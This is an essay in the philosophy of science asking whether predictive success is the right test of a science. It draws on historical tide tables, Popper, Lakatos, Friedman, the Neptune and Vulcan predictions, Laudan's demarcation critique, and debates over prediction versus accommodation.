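# Prediction, explanation and discovery: whether predictive success is the right test of a science

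## Three questions about prediction, and the terms they need

Philosophers of science study how scientists come to know things, what separates their work from other kinds of inquiry, and what the work is for. Prediction enters each of these discussions. Scientists test a theory by working out what they should observe if it is true, and then checking. Outside philosophy, people use prediction as a quick test of whether a subject is a science. The philosopher Tim Lewens, in *How Science Works*, counts physics and chemistry as clear cases of science, and history and literary studies as subjects that few people would think of as sciences. People are unsure about the subjects in between, and a common complaint about these is that the field "cannot predict anything, so it is not a science".

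The complaint mixes three questions. The first is whether a prediction that comes true is evidence for the claim behind it. The second is whether prediction separates science from everything else. Philosophers call the question of where that boundary lies the problem of demarcation. The third is whether prediction is the purpose of science.

A harbour's tide table is enough to distinguish the three questions. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) describes a table for London Bridge in a manuscript collected by the monk John of Wallingford, who died in 1245. At new or full moon, the table puts high water 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crosses the meridian, the line through due south where it stands highest. On each later day, high water comes 48 minutes later. The new moon crosses at about noon, so high water falls at 3:48 that afternoon, at 4:36 the next day and at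 7:48 on the fifth day after. In fifteen days the delays add up to twelve hours, and the same clock times repeat from the full moon.

If such a table is right every day for a year, a ship's captain has excellent reason to trust the rule. The captain can still think that a clerk who copies out tide times is doing no science, and that people who publish no forecasts may be doing plenty of it. The captain also need not believe that oceanographers study the sea in order to print tables. So a person can answer yes to the question about evidence and no to the questions about boundary and purpose without contradiction.

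Well-known thinkers have combined yes and no answers to these questions in other ways. Karl Popper made testable prediction the mark of a science but denied that predictive success makes a theory even probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicist David Deutsch accepts that predictions settle experimental tests, since scientists reject the theory whose predictions turn out false. But he argues that treating prediction as the purpose of a theory confuses means with ends, like saying that the purpose of a spaceship is to burn fuel.

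People have long disagreed about whether the purpose of science is prediction or explanation. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, collects statements on the question from several decades. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim wrote in 1948 that the major objective of research is to learn from experience so as to anticipate new occurrences and gain some control over them. Ernest Nagel wrote in 1961 that the distinctive aim of science is systematic and well-supported explanation. Albert Hofstadter had named both aims in 1951. The answer may differ between fields. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Prediction and explanation* contrasts developmental psychology, which mainly tries to explain how children change, with developmental medicine, which mainly tries to predict.

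### Prediction and its neighbours

A prediction is a claim about something the claimant does not yet know. The claim can be about the past, the present or the future. A geologist who says, before drilling, that a layer of rock will contain marine shells is making a prediction, although the animals died millions of years ago. It is still a prediction if a rival team drilled there last week and kept the result secret. Douglas likewise holds that someone who claims an event took place, without knowing that it did, is predicting, whatever other people know.

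Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that a prediction must be about the future. Cariani's *On Predicting* replies with the case of Simona, who takes a test at nine in the morning and leaves for a holiday without telling her friends how it went. Even if a computer marked the test at once, a friend can still sensibly say "I predict that she passed", although the result is already settled and only her friends' learning of it is in the future.

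A forecast is a prediction about the future. The entries in a tide table are forecasts, while the geologist's claim about the shells is a prediction but not a forecast. The everyday complaint is persuasive largely because people overlook this difference. A critic who says that geologists or historians cannot predict has often shown only that they cannot forecast.

A conditional prediction is a claim about what an observer will see if stated conditions hold. An example is "If a gale blows towards the shore, the water will stand higher than the listed height." Bede, the eighth-century English monk, knew that wind changes both the time and the height of high water. Someone can make this conditional claim without knowing whether a gale is coming, whereas a forecaster has to say what will happen. Experimenters mostly make conditional predictions, since they can create the conditions themselves.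 Physicists also speak more loosely of what a theory predicts. Cariani distinguishes this usage from the act of predicting. A theory's predictions in this sense are the statements that follow from it, whether or not anyone has ever made them.

Accommodation is fitting a theory to facts already known when the theorist built it. The eighteenth-century Liverpool tide tables are a clear example. Richard and George Holden started from a general method that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had derived from Newton's theory, then adjusted it to four years of observations by the Liverpool dockmaster, William Hutchinson. They had to scale it to the local range of the tide, set the delay between a new or full moon and the highest water, and weigh the Sun's influence against the Moon's. The finished method's agreement with those four years of observations is accommodation, while its agreement with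 the following year's tides is successful prediction.

Another case falls between these. Suppose an old logbook, which the Holdens had never consulted, recorded Liverpool tides from an earlier decade, and their method matched those records. The logbook's owner would already have known about those tides, but the Holdens would not have used them to develop their method. Philosophers call such a fact use-novel, meaning that the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, whether or not anyone already knew it.

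### Explanation, understanding and discovery

An explanation is an account of why or how something happened or is the case. The London Bridge rule contains none. For centuries people had rules of this kind without a good explanation for them. Bede supposed that the Moon blew on the water, and Leonardo da Vinci compared the tide to the Earth breathing. Galileo attributed the tides to the Earth's own motions, which he thought made the seas slosh in their basins. His theory implied one high water a day, but observers had recorded two since antiquity. A pilot who knew only the London rule would have forecast high water better than anyone who relied on Galileo's theory.

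Newton explained the tides in 1687. The Moon's gravity pulls hardest on the water nearest to it and least on the water on the far side of the Earth, so the ocean stretches into two slight bulges, one towards the Moon and one away from it. A harbour on the turning Earth passes through both in a little under 25 hours. High tide comes later each day because the Moon has moved along its orbit, and the Earth must turn a little further to catch up. The Sun raises smaller bulges, which add to the Moon's at new and full moon and make the largest tides.

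This explanation is not enough by itself to forecast the tide at a given harbour. *On the Empirical Laws of the Tides in the Port of London*, a nineteenth-century paper, explains why. Newton and Bernoulli had assumed that the water settles into a shape of equilibrium, and Pierre-Simon Laplace had assumed an ocean of uniform depth over the whole globe. These assumptions were so far from the facts that it was unclear whether the calculations would come even near the truth. The Holdens therefore needed Hutchinson's records. Up to 1884 the makers of the official American tables also worked from past observations at each port, according to NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction*.

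Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and it lets a person use an explanation as well as recite it. A student who can only repeat that the Moon's gravity causes the tides has an explanation but doesn't understand them. A student who understands the tides can also work out that, without the Sun, the difference between the large tides at new moon and the small ones a week later would vanish. Deutsch also distinguishes understanding from prediction, arguing that someone who memorises a formula for the positions of the planets can calculate any number of them but understands the planets' motions no better than someone who memorised a list of positions.

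Discovery is finding that something previously unknown exists or happens. In 1678 Francis Davenport of the East India Company wrote to London about the tides at the bar of Tonkin, in what is now Vietnam. He had first attributed their reported irregularity to the shape of the bay and the monsoon, and expected little regularity. Weeks of daily observation revealed a strict order. The water rose once a day, where most coasts have two tides, and twice a month it hardly moved at all. Nobody in London had predicted such a tide. The people who lived there knew the pattern well, and told Davenport how it changed between the halves of the year. Discovery, like prediction, is relative to what somebody already knows, and the pattern was a discovery for the Royal Society.

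The astronomer Edmond Halley, in *An Account of the Course of the Tides at Tonqueen*, published in 1684, turned Davenport's observations into a rule. In modern notation, the depth at high water in feet is

15 + 4.5 × (1 − cos 2θ),

where θ is the Moon's distance, as an angle along its path, from the nearer point at which it crosses the equator. At the crossing the depth is 15 feet and the sea stands still. It is 17¼ feet at 30 degrees, 21¾ at 60 and 24 at 90, where the tide is greatest. With this rule, Halley wrote, anyone could compute the time and height of the tides well enough, but to say why the Moon should act so oddly in this one place was "a task too hard for my undertaking". Newton offered a reason three years later: tides reach the port by two different routes and interfere with each other.

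Halley's paper illustrates most of these distinctions. The rule's fit with Davenport's records is accommodation. Halley adds that a Captain Knox found the rule to hold on a voyage in 1682. Knox's observations are use-novel if Halley did not use them to build the rule. Halley also thought it likely that the tides would run higher in years when the Moon strays 28½ degrees from the equator, as in 1671 and 1690, than in years when it strays only 18½, as in 1680, and he asked navigators to check. The claim about 1690 was a forecast, but the claims about 1671 and 1680 were just as much predictions, because Halley did not know how high the water had stood in those years.

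### How strongly an observation supports a claim

An observation supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation supports that claim over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

A captain wants to know whether a tide table is sound or its compiler wrote down times at random. A day counts as a hit when high water comes within half an hour of the listed time. Suppose a sound table gives a hit on nine days in ten, a probability of 0.9. High waters come roughly twelve hours apart, so a time picked at random falls within half an hour of one about one time in twelve, a probability of 0.083. The likelihood ratio of a hit is 0.9 divided by 0.083, or about 11.

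The captain then multiplies the odds that the table is sound by about 11 for each hit. If the odds started at 1 to 10, one hit brings them to about 11 to 10 and a second to about 12 to 1. A miss has a probability of 0.1 with a sound table and 0.917 with a random one, so it cuts the odds to about a ninth of their previous value.

If the compiler instead predicts only that the water will rise at some point during the day, the prediction is equally certain to come true whether or not the compiler knows anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. A correct prediction supports a claim only if success was less probable under the rival claim, which is why vague predictions provide so little evidence.

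This arithmetic doesn't depend on when the observation was made, or on who knew about it and when. A tide observed in 1671 can have as high a ratio as one observed next week. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus survey considerable disagreement over whether successfully predicting something unexpected has special value as evidence.

### Means and ends

A thing is a means when somebody wants it for what it helps them get, and an end in itself when it is worth having apart from that. Davenport's directions were a means of bringing ships over a sandbar. Davenport wrote that it was enough for any man's benefit to know when flood and ebb begin, and that the causes were a subject "fitter for Philosophers than Seamen". Newton wanted the causes, but Walsh (2018), in *Natural Histories and Newton's Theory of the Tides*, finds that he gladly built on seamen's records of the tides and objected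 only to treating such records as the end goal of the investigation.

The same result can serve several purposes, or be both a goal in itself and a means to another. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1842 remarked that laws of the tides drawn from observation served both to predict the tides and to test theories about them. An accurate forecast is the goal of the work for a harbourmaster, but a theorist can also use it to find out whether an explanation is true.

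Deutsch and Douglas disagree about the goals of science. Deutsch holds that its real purpose is to explain the world, and that passing experimental tests is one of many things a theory must do to achieve that. Douglas counts explanation and prediction as two goals that support each other, and values scientific explanations for the new predictions they help people generate. If Deutsch is right, a field whose members forecast badly may still be achieving the purpose of science, provided they have some other way to test their explanations. On Douglas's view, bad forecasting need not count against the field either, because a prediction can concern the past. But she considers an explanation that yields no new predictions of any kind scientifically suspect.

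## The case for making prediction the mark of a science

Some philosophers go further than Douglas and hold that a field is a science only if the people in it make predictions that could turn out wrong. They argue that people who already know what happened can usually find an explanation that fits. If their theory is loose enough to have explained the opposite outcome just as well, they have learned nothing from the outcome.

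Someone who makes a prediction commits to an answer before knowing whether it is right. If a geologist says that the drill will bring up marine shells and it brings up none, something the geologist believed was false, and there is a reason to look for the mistake. The members of a field can correct their beliefs about the world only if they make claims that observation could contradict. On this view, a field whose members never make such claims is not a science, however satisfying its explanations are.

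### Popper and Lakatos

In *Science* (1957), the text of a 1953 lecture, Popper traces the argument back to Vienna in 1919. His friends admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the psychology of Alfred Adler, who attributed much behaviour to feelings of inferiority. They were impressed that these theories seemed to explain everything. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child.

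Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive into something admirable. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, so one needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the other that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. Admirers saw this as the theories' great strength, but he came to see it as their weakness. By contrast, observations of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted Einstein's theory of gravitation.

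Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. A theory that no conceivable event could refute is not scientific. A confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected a result that contradicts the theory. A compiler of tide tables who predicts only that the water will rise at some point today takes no such risk, and Popper accused astrologers of making similarly vague predictions.

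Popper objected to Marxism for a different reason. He thought Marx's early claims about the coming revolution were testable and had turned out false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Anyone can rescue a theory this way, but doing so lowers or destroys its scientific standing.

Popper required scientific theories to risk being wrong, not to predict successfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with the nineteenth-century writers William Whewell and John Herschel, who thought that a hypothesis about unobservable things deserved acceptance only if its surprising predictions came true. For Popper, a theory whose predictions fail is false but still scientific. A critic who dismisses a field because its forecasts turn out badly is therefore not applying Popper's test, which a field fails only if its members make no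 claims that observation could contradict.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, thought we should judge research programmes rather than one theory at a time. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members hold on to, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they need to draw testable consequences from the core. When an observation goes against them, the members change something in the belt, so the programme becomes a series of theories. Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observers go on to find those facts. He considered a programme pseudoscientific to the extent that it is not theoretically progressive. He thus allowed the rescues that Popper distrusted, provided that each one made a new prediction that could fail.

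### Friedman and instrumentalism

The economist Milton Friedman gave prediction a larger role in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Critics had long complained that economists make plainly untrue assumptions, for example that business owners do nothing but maximise profit. According to Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, Friedman answered that the goal of a science is correct prediction, and that the only evidence that bears on a theory is evidence about the class of phenomena it is meant to predict.

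Friedman imagined predicting where leaves will grow densely on a tree by assuming that each leaf works out how to get the most sunlight. Leaves don't calculate anything, but he held that this falsehood does not count against the hypothesis if the predicted densities are right, because the hypothesis is about the density of leaves. Similarly, an observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion before each one.

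Friedman also thought little of explanation, a word he often put in quotation marks, because any set of facts is consistent with endlessly many hypotheses. If a tax on a product raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax, the cause could be competition among firms that will supply any quantity at a constant cost, or a monopolist facing demand of a particular shape. Picchio suggests that Friedman inferred from such cases that scientists can never tell whether they have truly explained something and should concentrate on predicting. But Picchio points out that some basic testing would probably settle which account of the tax is right.

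Most readers have taken the essay as a statement of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe how things are. Instrumentalism makes prediction the goal of science, and Popper rejected it. In "The Aim of Science" (1957; a version is in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper, 1996), he proposed that science aims to find satisfactory explanations of whatever strikes people as needing explanation. A satisfactory explanation must logically imply the thing it explains, must not be known to be false, and must have testable consequences other than the thing it explains. Popper's example of failure is the claim that the sea is rough because Neptune is angry, when the only sign of Neptune's anger is the rough sea. Adding an unrelated testable claim, such as that these plums are juicy, doesn't make the explanation satisfactory, so Popper also required explanations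 to use universal laws, which people can test anywhere and at any time.

Popper agreed that some products of science are only tools. His example was navigation tables, and the Liverpool tide tables would be another. A navigator can keep using rules based on Newton's theory after physicists have refuted it, because the rules still work within their limits. If two theories give the same answers in every practical use, an instrumentalist has no reason to choose between them, but a theorist will look for an untested situation in which they disagree, hoping to refute one. Theorists value predictions almost entirely as tests of this kind. Popper admitted that a determined instrumentalist could explain away all his arguments, but he thought them sufficient anyway.

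### Neptune and Vulcan

The nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same reasoning to make two risky predictions. Their results show how much a failed prediction can establish.

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. To calculate that path they needed Newton's law of gravitation and auxiliary assumptions about the masses of the Sun and the known planets, the accuracy of the observations, and the absence of any other body massive enough to affect its orbit. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then T and A are not both true, but logic alone doesn't determine which is false. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

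According to *Game of Orbits* (2018), one suggestion at the time was that Newton's law was inaccurate at distances as great as that of Uranus. Le Verrier kept the law and supposed instead that there was another large planet. He calculated its position from Uranus's deviations and presented a first result on 1 June 1846. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) reproduces his letter of 18 September telling Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, that the next few months would be a good time to look. On the night of 23 September, Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune about 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, less than two widths of the full Moon.

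Le Verrier then returned to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly forward, and the pull of the known planets does not account for all of the movement. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) puts the unexplained part at 43 arcseconds per century on modern figures, or one degree in more than 8,000 years. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) describes Le Verrier as unwilling to give up Newtonian gravity. In 1859 he proposed another planet, or a belt of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit.

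The planet came to be called Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) reports that Le Verrier predicted a mass one-seventeenth of Mercury's, a distance from the Sun about 0.14 of the Earth's, and an orbit tilted by about 12 degrees. People even reported seeing it. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes a man at Orgères named Lescarbault who said he had seen a planet cross the face of the Sun.

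Nobody confirmed any of them. The best time to look was during a total eclipse, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) reports that the astronomer Charles Perrine photographed the sky around the eclipsed Sun from Sumatra in 1901 and ruled out any body brighter than magnitude 5, the brightness of a faint star visible to the naked eye. Perrine concluded that the cause of Mercury's motion "must be sought elsewhere". Photographs from later eclipses lowered the limit to magnitude 8, about sixteen times fainter. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravitation, without an extra planet, but some opponents of relativity went on promoting Vulcan.

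So the error lay in an auxiliary assumption in the case of Uranus and in Newton's theory itself in the case of Mercury, and nobody in 1859 could have known this by logic. Popper's rules would not have helped either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper allowed scientists to change an auxiliary hypothesis as long as the change led to new predictions that observers could refute. Neptune and Vulcan both met this condition, since astronomers could look for either planet with a telescope. In Lakatos's terms, both proposals were theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was empirically progressive. Lakatos held that one programme defeats another by being more empirically progressive over the long run, which sets no date by which astronomers should have abandoned Newton's theory.

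The failure to find Vulcan did not refute Newton's law, and neither had the behaviour of Uranus. The law's defenders could still say that the matter near the Sun was spread among many bodies too faint for Perrine's plates. But each search made this defence harder to sustain, because the bodies had to be too dim to photograph and still massive enough to shift Mercury's orbit. Scientists can therefore infer from a failed prediction that they have made a mistake somewhere, but they need further tests to find out where. The case for prediction still holds as long as they also test the explanations they give when predictions fail.

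### Economists look under the hood

Friedman's essay has a related weakness. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguishes the assumptions from which economists derive a hypothesis from auxiliary assumptions about the setting in which they test it. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, the test result is weaker evidence for or against the hypothesis. Suppose an economist tests a theory of wages on data from several towns, assuming that workers can move freely between them. If they can't, a correct prediction does little to support the theory and a wrong one does little to refute it. It therefore matters whether at least some assumptions are realistic.

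Picchio reports that the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg objected that Friedman took it for granted that economic theory predicts well. Rosenberg argued that Friedman's critics complained about the theory's assumptions because they were dissatisfied with its predictions.

Daniel Hausman objects to Friedman that even an economist who only wants correct predictions has reason to examine a theory's assumptions, since false ones can show where the predictions are likely to fail next. He compares the economist to someone buying a used car who wants one that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably. A road test is not the only relevant evidence, because a look under the hood can reveal a worn part that has not failed yet.

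Picchio argues that Friedman did this in 1968, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. His subject was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. Many economists believed that a government could use the pattern to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Friedman asked what workers would believe. When the government increases the money supply, prices rise faster than wages. Labour becomes cheaper for employers in real terms, so they hire more. Workers still judge their pay by the old prices, so they think they are better off and supply more labour. Eventually they notice what their wages will buy and demand higher pay, and unemployment returns to its former level while inflation stays higher.

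The Phillips curve had been predicting well until then, so Friedman's 1953 rule gave him no reason to ask about the workers' beliefs behind it. His diagnosis led him to predict that inflation and unemployment could rise together, and they did in the recession of 1973 to 1975. The historian James Forder disputes the usual story of how economists used the curve, so the episode is better evidence about Friedman's reasoning than about the profession's mistakes. A prediction about inflation and unemployment did settle the matter, as the 1953 essay required. But governments had to choose a policy before those figures existed, and at that point the reasoning about workers' beliefs was the best evidence that the pattern would break down.

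Some economists who defend Friedman, among them Lawrence Boland in 1979, accept that he was an instrumentalist. An instrumentalist doesn't claim that a theory's assumptions are true, so showing that they are false is no objection. This reply answers critics who want true theories for their own sake, but it does not answer Hausman, whose car buyer cares only about performance.

Other defenders deny that Friedman's claim was so stark. Hoyningen-Huene traces the essay to the "ideal types" of the sociologist Max Weber, deliberately simplified pictures of social life. On this reading, it makes sense that significant theories have unrealistic assumptions, and it is a mistake to ask whether Friedman was an instrumentalist or a realist. The philosopher Kevin Hoover even reads him as someone who sought the true causes of economic events. These interpretations make Friedman's position easier to defend,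 but they make the essay a weaker argument for judging theories by their predictions alone.

### Laudan's objection

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the whole attempt to draw a boundary between science and non-science. He argued that a useful boundary must match the clear cases people already agree on and show that scientific claims have better evidence behind them, and that Popper's criterion does neither. It counts flat-Earthers, creationists and astrologers as scientific if they are prepared to name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. Worse, it counts any doctrine that researchers have tested and refuted as scientific, because the refutation proves that the doctrine was testable.

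Laudan added that the criterion leaves the status of existence claims unclear, such as the claim that there is a planet closer to the Sun than the Earth. No search could refute the bare claim that something circles the Sun inside Mercury's orbit, because the object might always be too small to see. Astronomers could test Le Verrier's proposal of such a planet, Vulcan, only because he had specified its mass and orbit.

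Laudan thought that calling physics more testable than astrology does not help separate science from non-science, because a claim's testability depends on what it says and not on whether there is evidence for it. He thought requiring successful predictions would not help either, because some scientific theories have made many surprising predictions that came true and others have made few or none. Good evidence is not enough to make a field a science, since people have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint and nobody calls carpentry a science. Laudan proposed dropping the word "unscientific" and asking only how well the evidence supports a claim.

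Popper's remarks on Marxism suggest the reply that what matters is how people behave after a prediction fails. An astrologer who names an observation that would refute their theory, sees it happen and carries on regardless was never really prepared to change their mind. Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, makes a similar point about creationists. Their claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old is testable and false. Faced with the evidence, they answer that the dating methods are flawed, that the laws of physics have changed, or that God made the world look old. The last answer leaves nothing to test, whereas astronomers could test Le Verrier's answer to the trouble with Uranus by pointing a telescope where he said to look.

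Pigliucci also rejects Laudan's demand for conditions that all sciences, and only sciences, meet. Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out that people use the word "game" without difficulty even though no such conditions define it. Pigliucci treats science as the same kind of concept and rates fields on two scales, empirical support and theoretical understanding. Particle physics and evolutionary biology score high on both, and astrology scores low on both. Superstring physics has a sophisticated theory but almost no contact with new evidence. Researchers might one day put numbers on these scales, though Pigliucci expects the details to be controversial.

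*Sciences and Pseudosciences* notes that Laudan had not ruled out a successful criterion in future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, work on the problem waned after his paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a revival after the University of Chicago Press published a volume of replies.

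Pigliucci still draws a boundary around science, though a blurred one, and he does not rely on prediction alone to draw it. But someone who says that a field "cannot predict anything, so it is not a science" needs only the weaker claim that every science must make predictions. Laudan's list of flat-Earthers and astrologers shows only that testability is not enough to make something a science, so it does not count against this claim. His better evidence against it is the existence claims and the conjectures that scientists discuss before anyone knows how to test them. These are a problem for a rule that every scientific statement must be testable, but much less of a problem for a rule that members of a field must test some of their claims against observations that could contradict them. Geologists and historians can meet that second rule without forecasting anything.

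## Whether a correct prediction counts for more than a known fact explained

Scientists can test a theory against facts discovered after it was proposed or against facts already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed over whether the newly discovered facts are better evidence. Whewell held that when a theory foretells something surprising and it happens, luck cannot explain the success, so the theory must be true. Mill thought such successes were bound to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them. Philosophers now call Whewell's side predictivism, the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theorist predicted it than if the theorist designed the theory to fit it.

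John Maynard Keynes, in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, explained why predictivism is tempting even if it is wrong. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for it, while someone who proposes it afterwards may have no reason except that it fits. The early hypothesis is then better supported because of that prior reason, not because it came first. If it was only a guess, Keynes wrote, the luck of having come first adds nothing to its value.

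The philosopher Colin Howson sided with Keynes, and a numerical example shows his argument. Suppose two theories are equally probable at the start. One implies that some quantity equals 7, and the other allows ten values, all equally likely. Experimenters measure the quantity and get 7. This result was certain under the first theory and had one chance in ten under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the odds move from even to 10 to 1 in favour of the first. Defenders of the second theory can now set their adjustable quantity to 7, and their theory will fit as well as its rival. But that version had only a tenth of the theory's initial probability. The ratio is 10 whether the measurement came before or after the theories.

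By this reasoning, an old fact can be strong evidence. Ancient astronomers knew that the planets sometimes seem to reverse direction against the stars. On Copernicus's theory this has to happen, because the Earth periodically passes other planets as they all circle the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a small circle to each planet's motion and adjust it until the path came out right. The philosopher John Worrall argues that the reversals therefore support Copernicus's theory outright, but support Ptolemy's only if there is separate evidence that the Earth is at the centre.

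### Facts the theorist did not use

Popper and Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the result when the theorist proposed the theory. This made the strength of evidence depend on dates, and from the 1970s philosophers turned instead to use-novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not use the result to build the theory. The standard example is Mercury's unexplained motion, which astronomers had known about since 1859. On the usual account, Einstein did not use it to build general relativity, so it counts as novel for that theory.

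Use-novelty makes the evidence depend on what went on in the theorist's mind. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions do not affect how well supported the theory is. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* adds the practical objection that historians who study a theorist's work closely often cannot agree on whether the theorist used a given fact, so working scientists are unlikely to settle the question routinely.

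Worrall's later account avoids the psychology. On this account, a fact is evidence for a theory only if a theorist would not have needed it to fix some adjustable part of the theory. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light. A physicist can calculate it by passing the light through two slits and measuring the spacing of the bright and dark stripes. The theory with that wavelength filled in will then give the right stripes, but this is no evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that is evidence. Eric Barnes objects that this criterion is too strict. Physicists had to fix more than twenty quantities in the standard model of particle physics by experiment, and it would be odd to say that none of those experiments supports the model.

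Ronald Giere took a more extreme view, arguing that facts used to build a theory cannot support it at all, because they had no chance of refuting it. Howson answered with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times. Say that 600 of 1,000 draws are black, and the person infers that between 57 and 63 per cent of the tickets are black. The only evidence for this hypothesis is the draws it was built from, yet they support it very well. If half the tickets were black, the chance of drawing 600 or more black tickets would be less than one in a billion.

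Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, located Giere's mistake in the phrase "no matter what". The person at the urn would have found a hypothesis to fit no matter what the draws were, but it does not follow that the hypothesis would have fitted whether or not it was true. Giere's view also implies that if a theorist revises a well-tested theory to fit one more fact, the revised theory loses the support of all the old facts too, because the theorist designed it to keep fitting them. Dellsén (2025) calls this consequence absurd in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*.

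### Ninety-nine correct calls

Most predictivists now accept that accommodated facts give a theory some support, but they disagree about why predicted facts might give it more. Strong predictivists say prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists say it is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable way of arriving at theories. The best-known argument for the weak view is in Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988).

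Maher imagines a person who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, records the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. A second person predicts all 100 tosses before the coin is thrown. The first 99 predictions prove right, and the hundredth is for heads. Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the hundredth toss at about a half in the first case and close to one in the second.

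Probability theory supports their view. Suppose there is one chance in a million, before any tosses, that the second person has a reliable method of calling this coin. Someone with such a method would get all 99 tosses right, while someone guessing would do so with probability (½)^99, or about one in 6 × 10^29. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6 × 10^29, which raises the odds that the method is reliable from one to a million to about 6 × 10^23 to 1. Anybody can read back a list, so the first person's performance has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds that this person can foresee the next toss stay at one to a million.

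Keynes can accept every step of this. The date on which the second person spoke adds nothing by itself, but that person's success is evidence about the method that the list of tosses doesn't contain. Maher also finds that prediction loses its advantage over accommodation if people are already certain that the caller is guessing, or already certain that the method works, because 99 correct calls then cannot change their minds.

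Marc Lange found another case in which the advantage of prediction disappears. If the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, almost everyone will trust the person who watched them about as much as the person who predicted them, because the pattern is obvious. Prediction matters most when people cannot tell from the theory and the data alone whether something real connects the facts.

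A run of correct predictions is also much weaker evidence if somebody has picked it out from many attempts. *Predictions are overrated* (2020), a post on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's blog Backreaction, describes a stock-market fraud that works this way. Suppose three guesses cover everything that prices might do in a week, and the fraudster sends each guess to 900 of 2,700 people. The fraudster then writes only to the 900 who received the correct forecast, then to the 300 who get a second one, and ends with 100 people who have seen three in a row. There would be 100 such people whether or not the fraudster knew anything about shares, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Nobody could do the same with Maher's coin, because it would take about 6 × 10^29 letters to be sure of one perfect run.

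Hossenfelder concludes that predictions help outsiders decide how far to trust scientists but should not decide whether a theory is good. She would judge a theory by its explanatory power, which is greater the more data the theory fits and the fewer assumptions it needs. She points out that theorists sometimes improve a theory after new data are collected. Paul Dirac's equation implied a positively charged counterpart of the electron. He first took this to be the proton, so he had to assume that the large difference in mass didn't matter. He could drop that assumption after the positron was discovered. Judging epidemic models by their predictions is also a problem, because forecasting the number of cases means forecasting what political leaders will do.

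Her charge that Popper and Lakatos are to blame for the confusion is unfair to Popper, who asked that predictions be risky, not that they succeed. The rest of her argument is close to weak predictivism. She grants that demanding predictions is a useful rule of thumb because it stops scientists from adding details to a theory after seeing the data. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that probability theory makes no distinction between predicting in advance and predicting after the fact, but that scientific practice needs one. Howson's calculation with the ten values requires knowing how many values the theory allowed before the measurement, and people who have just seen the answer are poor judges of that.

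### Curves that fit too well

A successful prediction can show that the theorist did not fit the data too closely, a mistake statisticians call overfitting. Measurements contain errors. A scientist who plots ten measurements can always draw a curve that passes through every point, but the errors partly determine its shape, so it will usually predict the eleventh badly.

The usual remedy is to penalize flexibility. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a type of curve will predict new data. The estimate is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best curve of that type gives to the existing data, minus the number of adjustable quantities in the curve. A straight line has two, its height and its slope, and a cubic has four. The cubic therefore scores better only if it makes the data more than e², or about 7.4, times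 as probable as the line does. Otherwise the line scores better, even though the cubic passes closer to the points.

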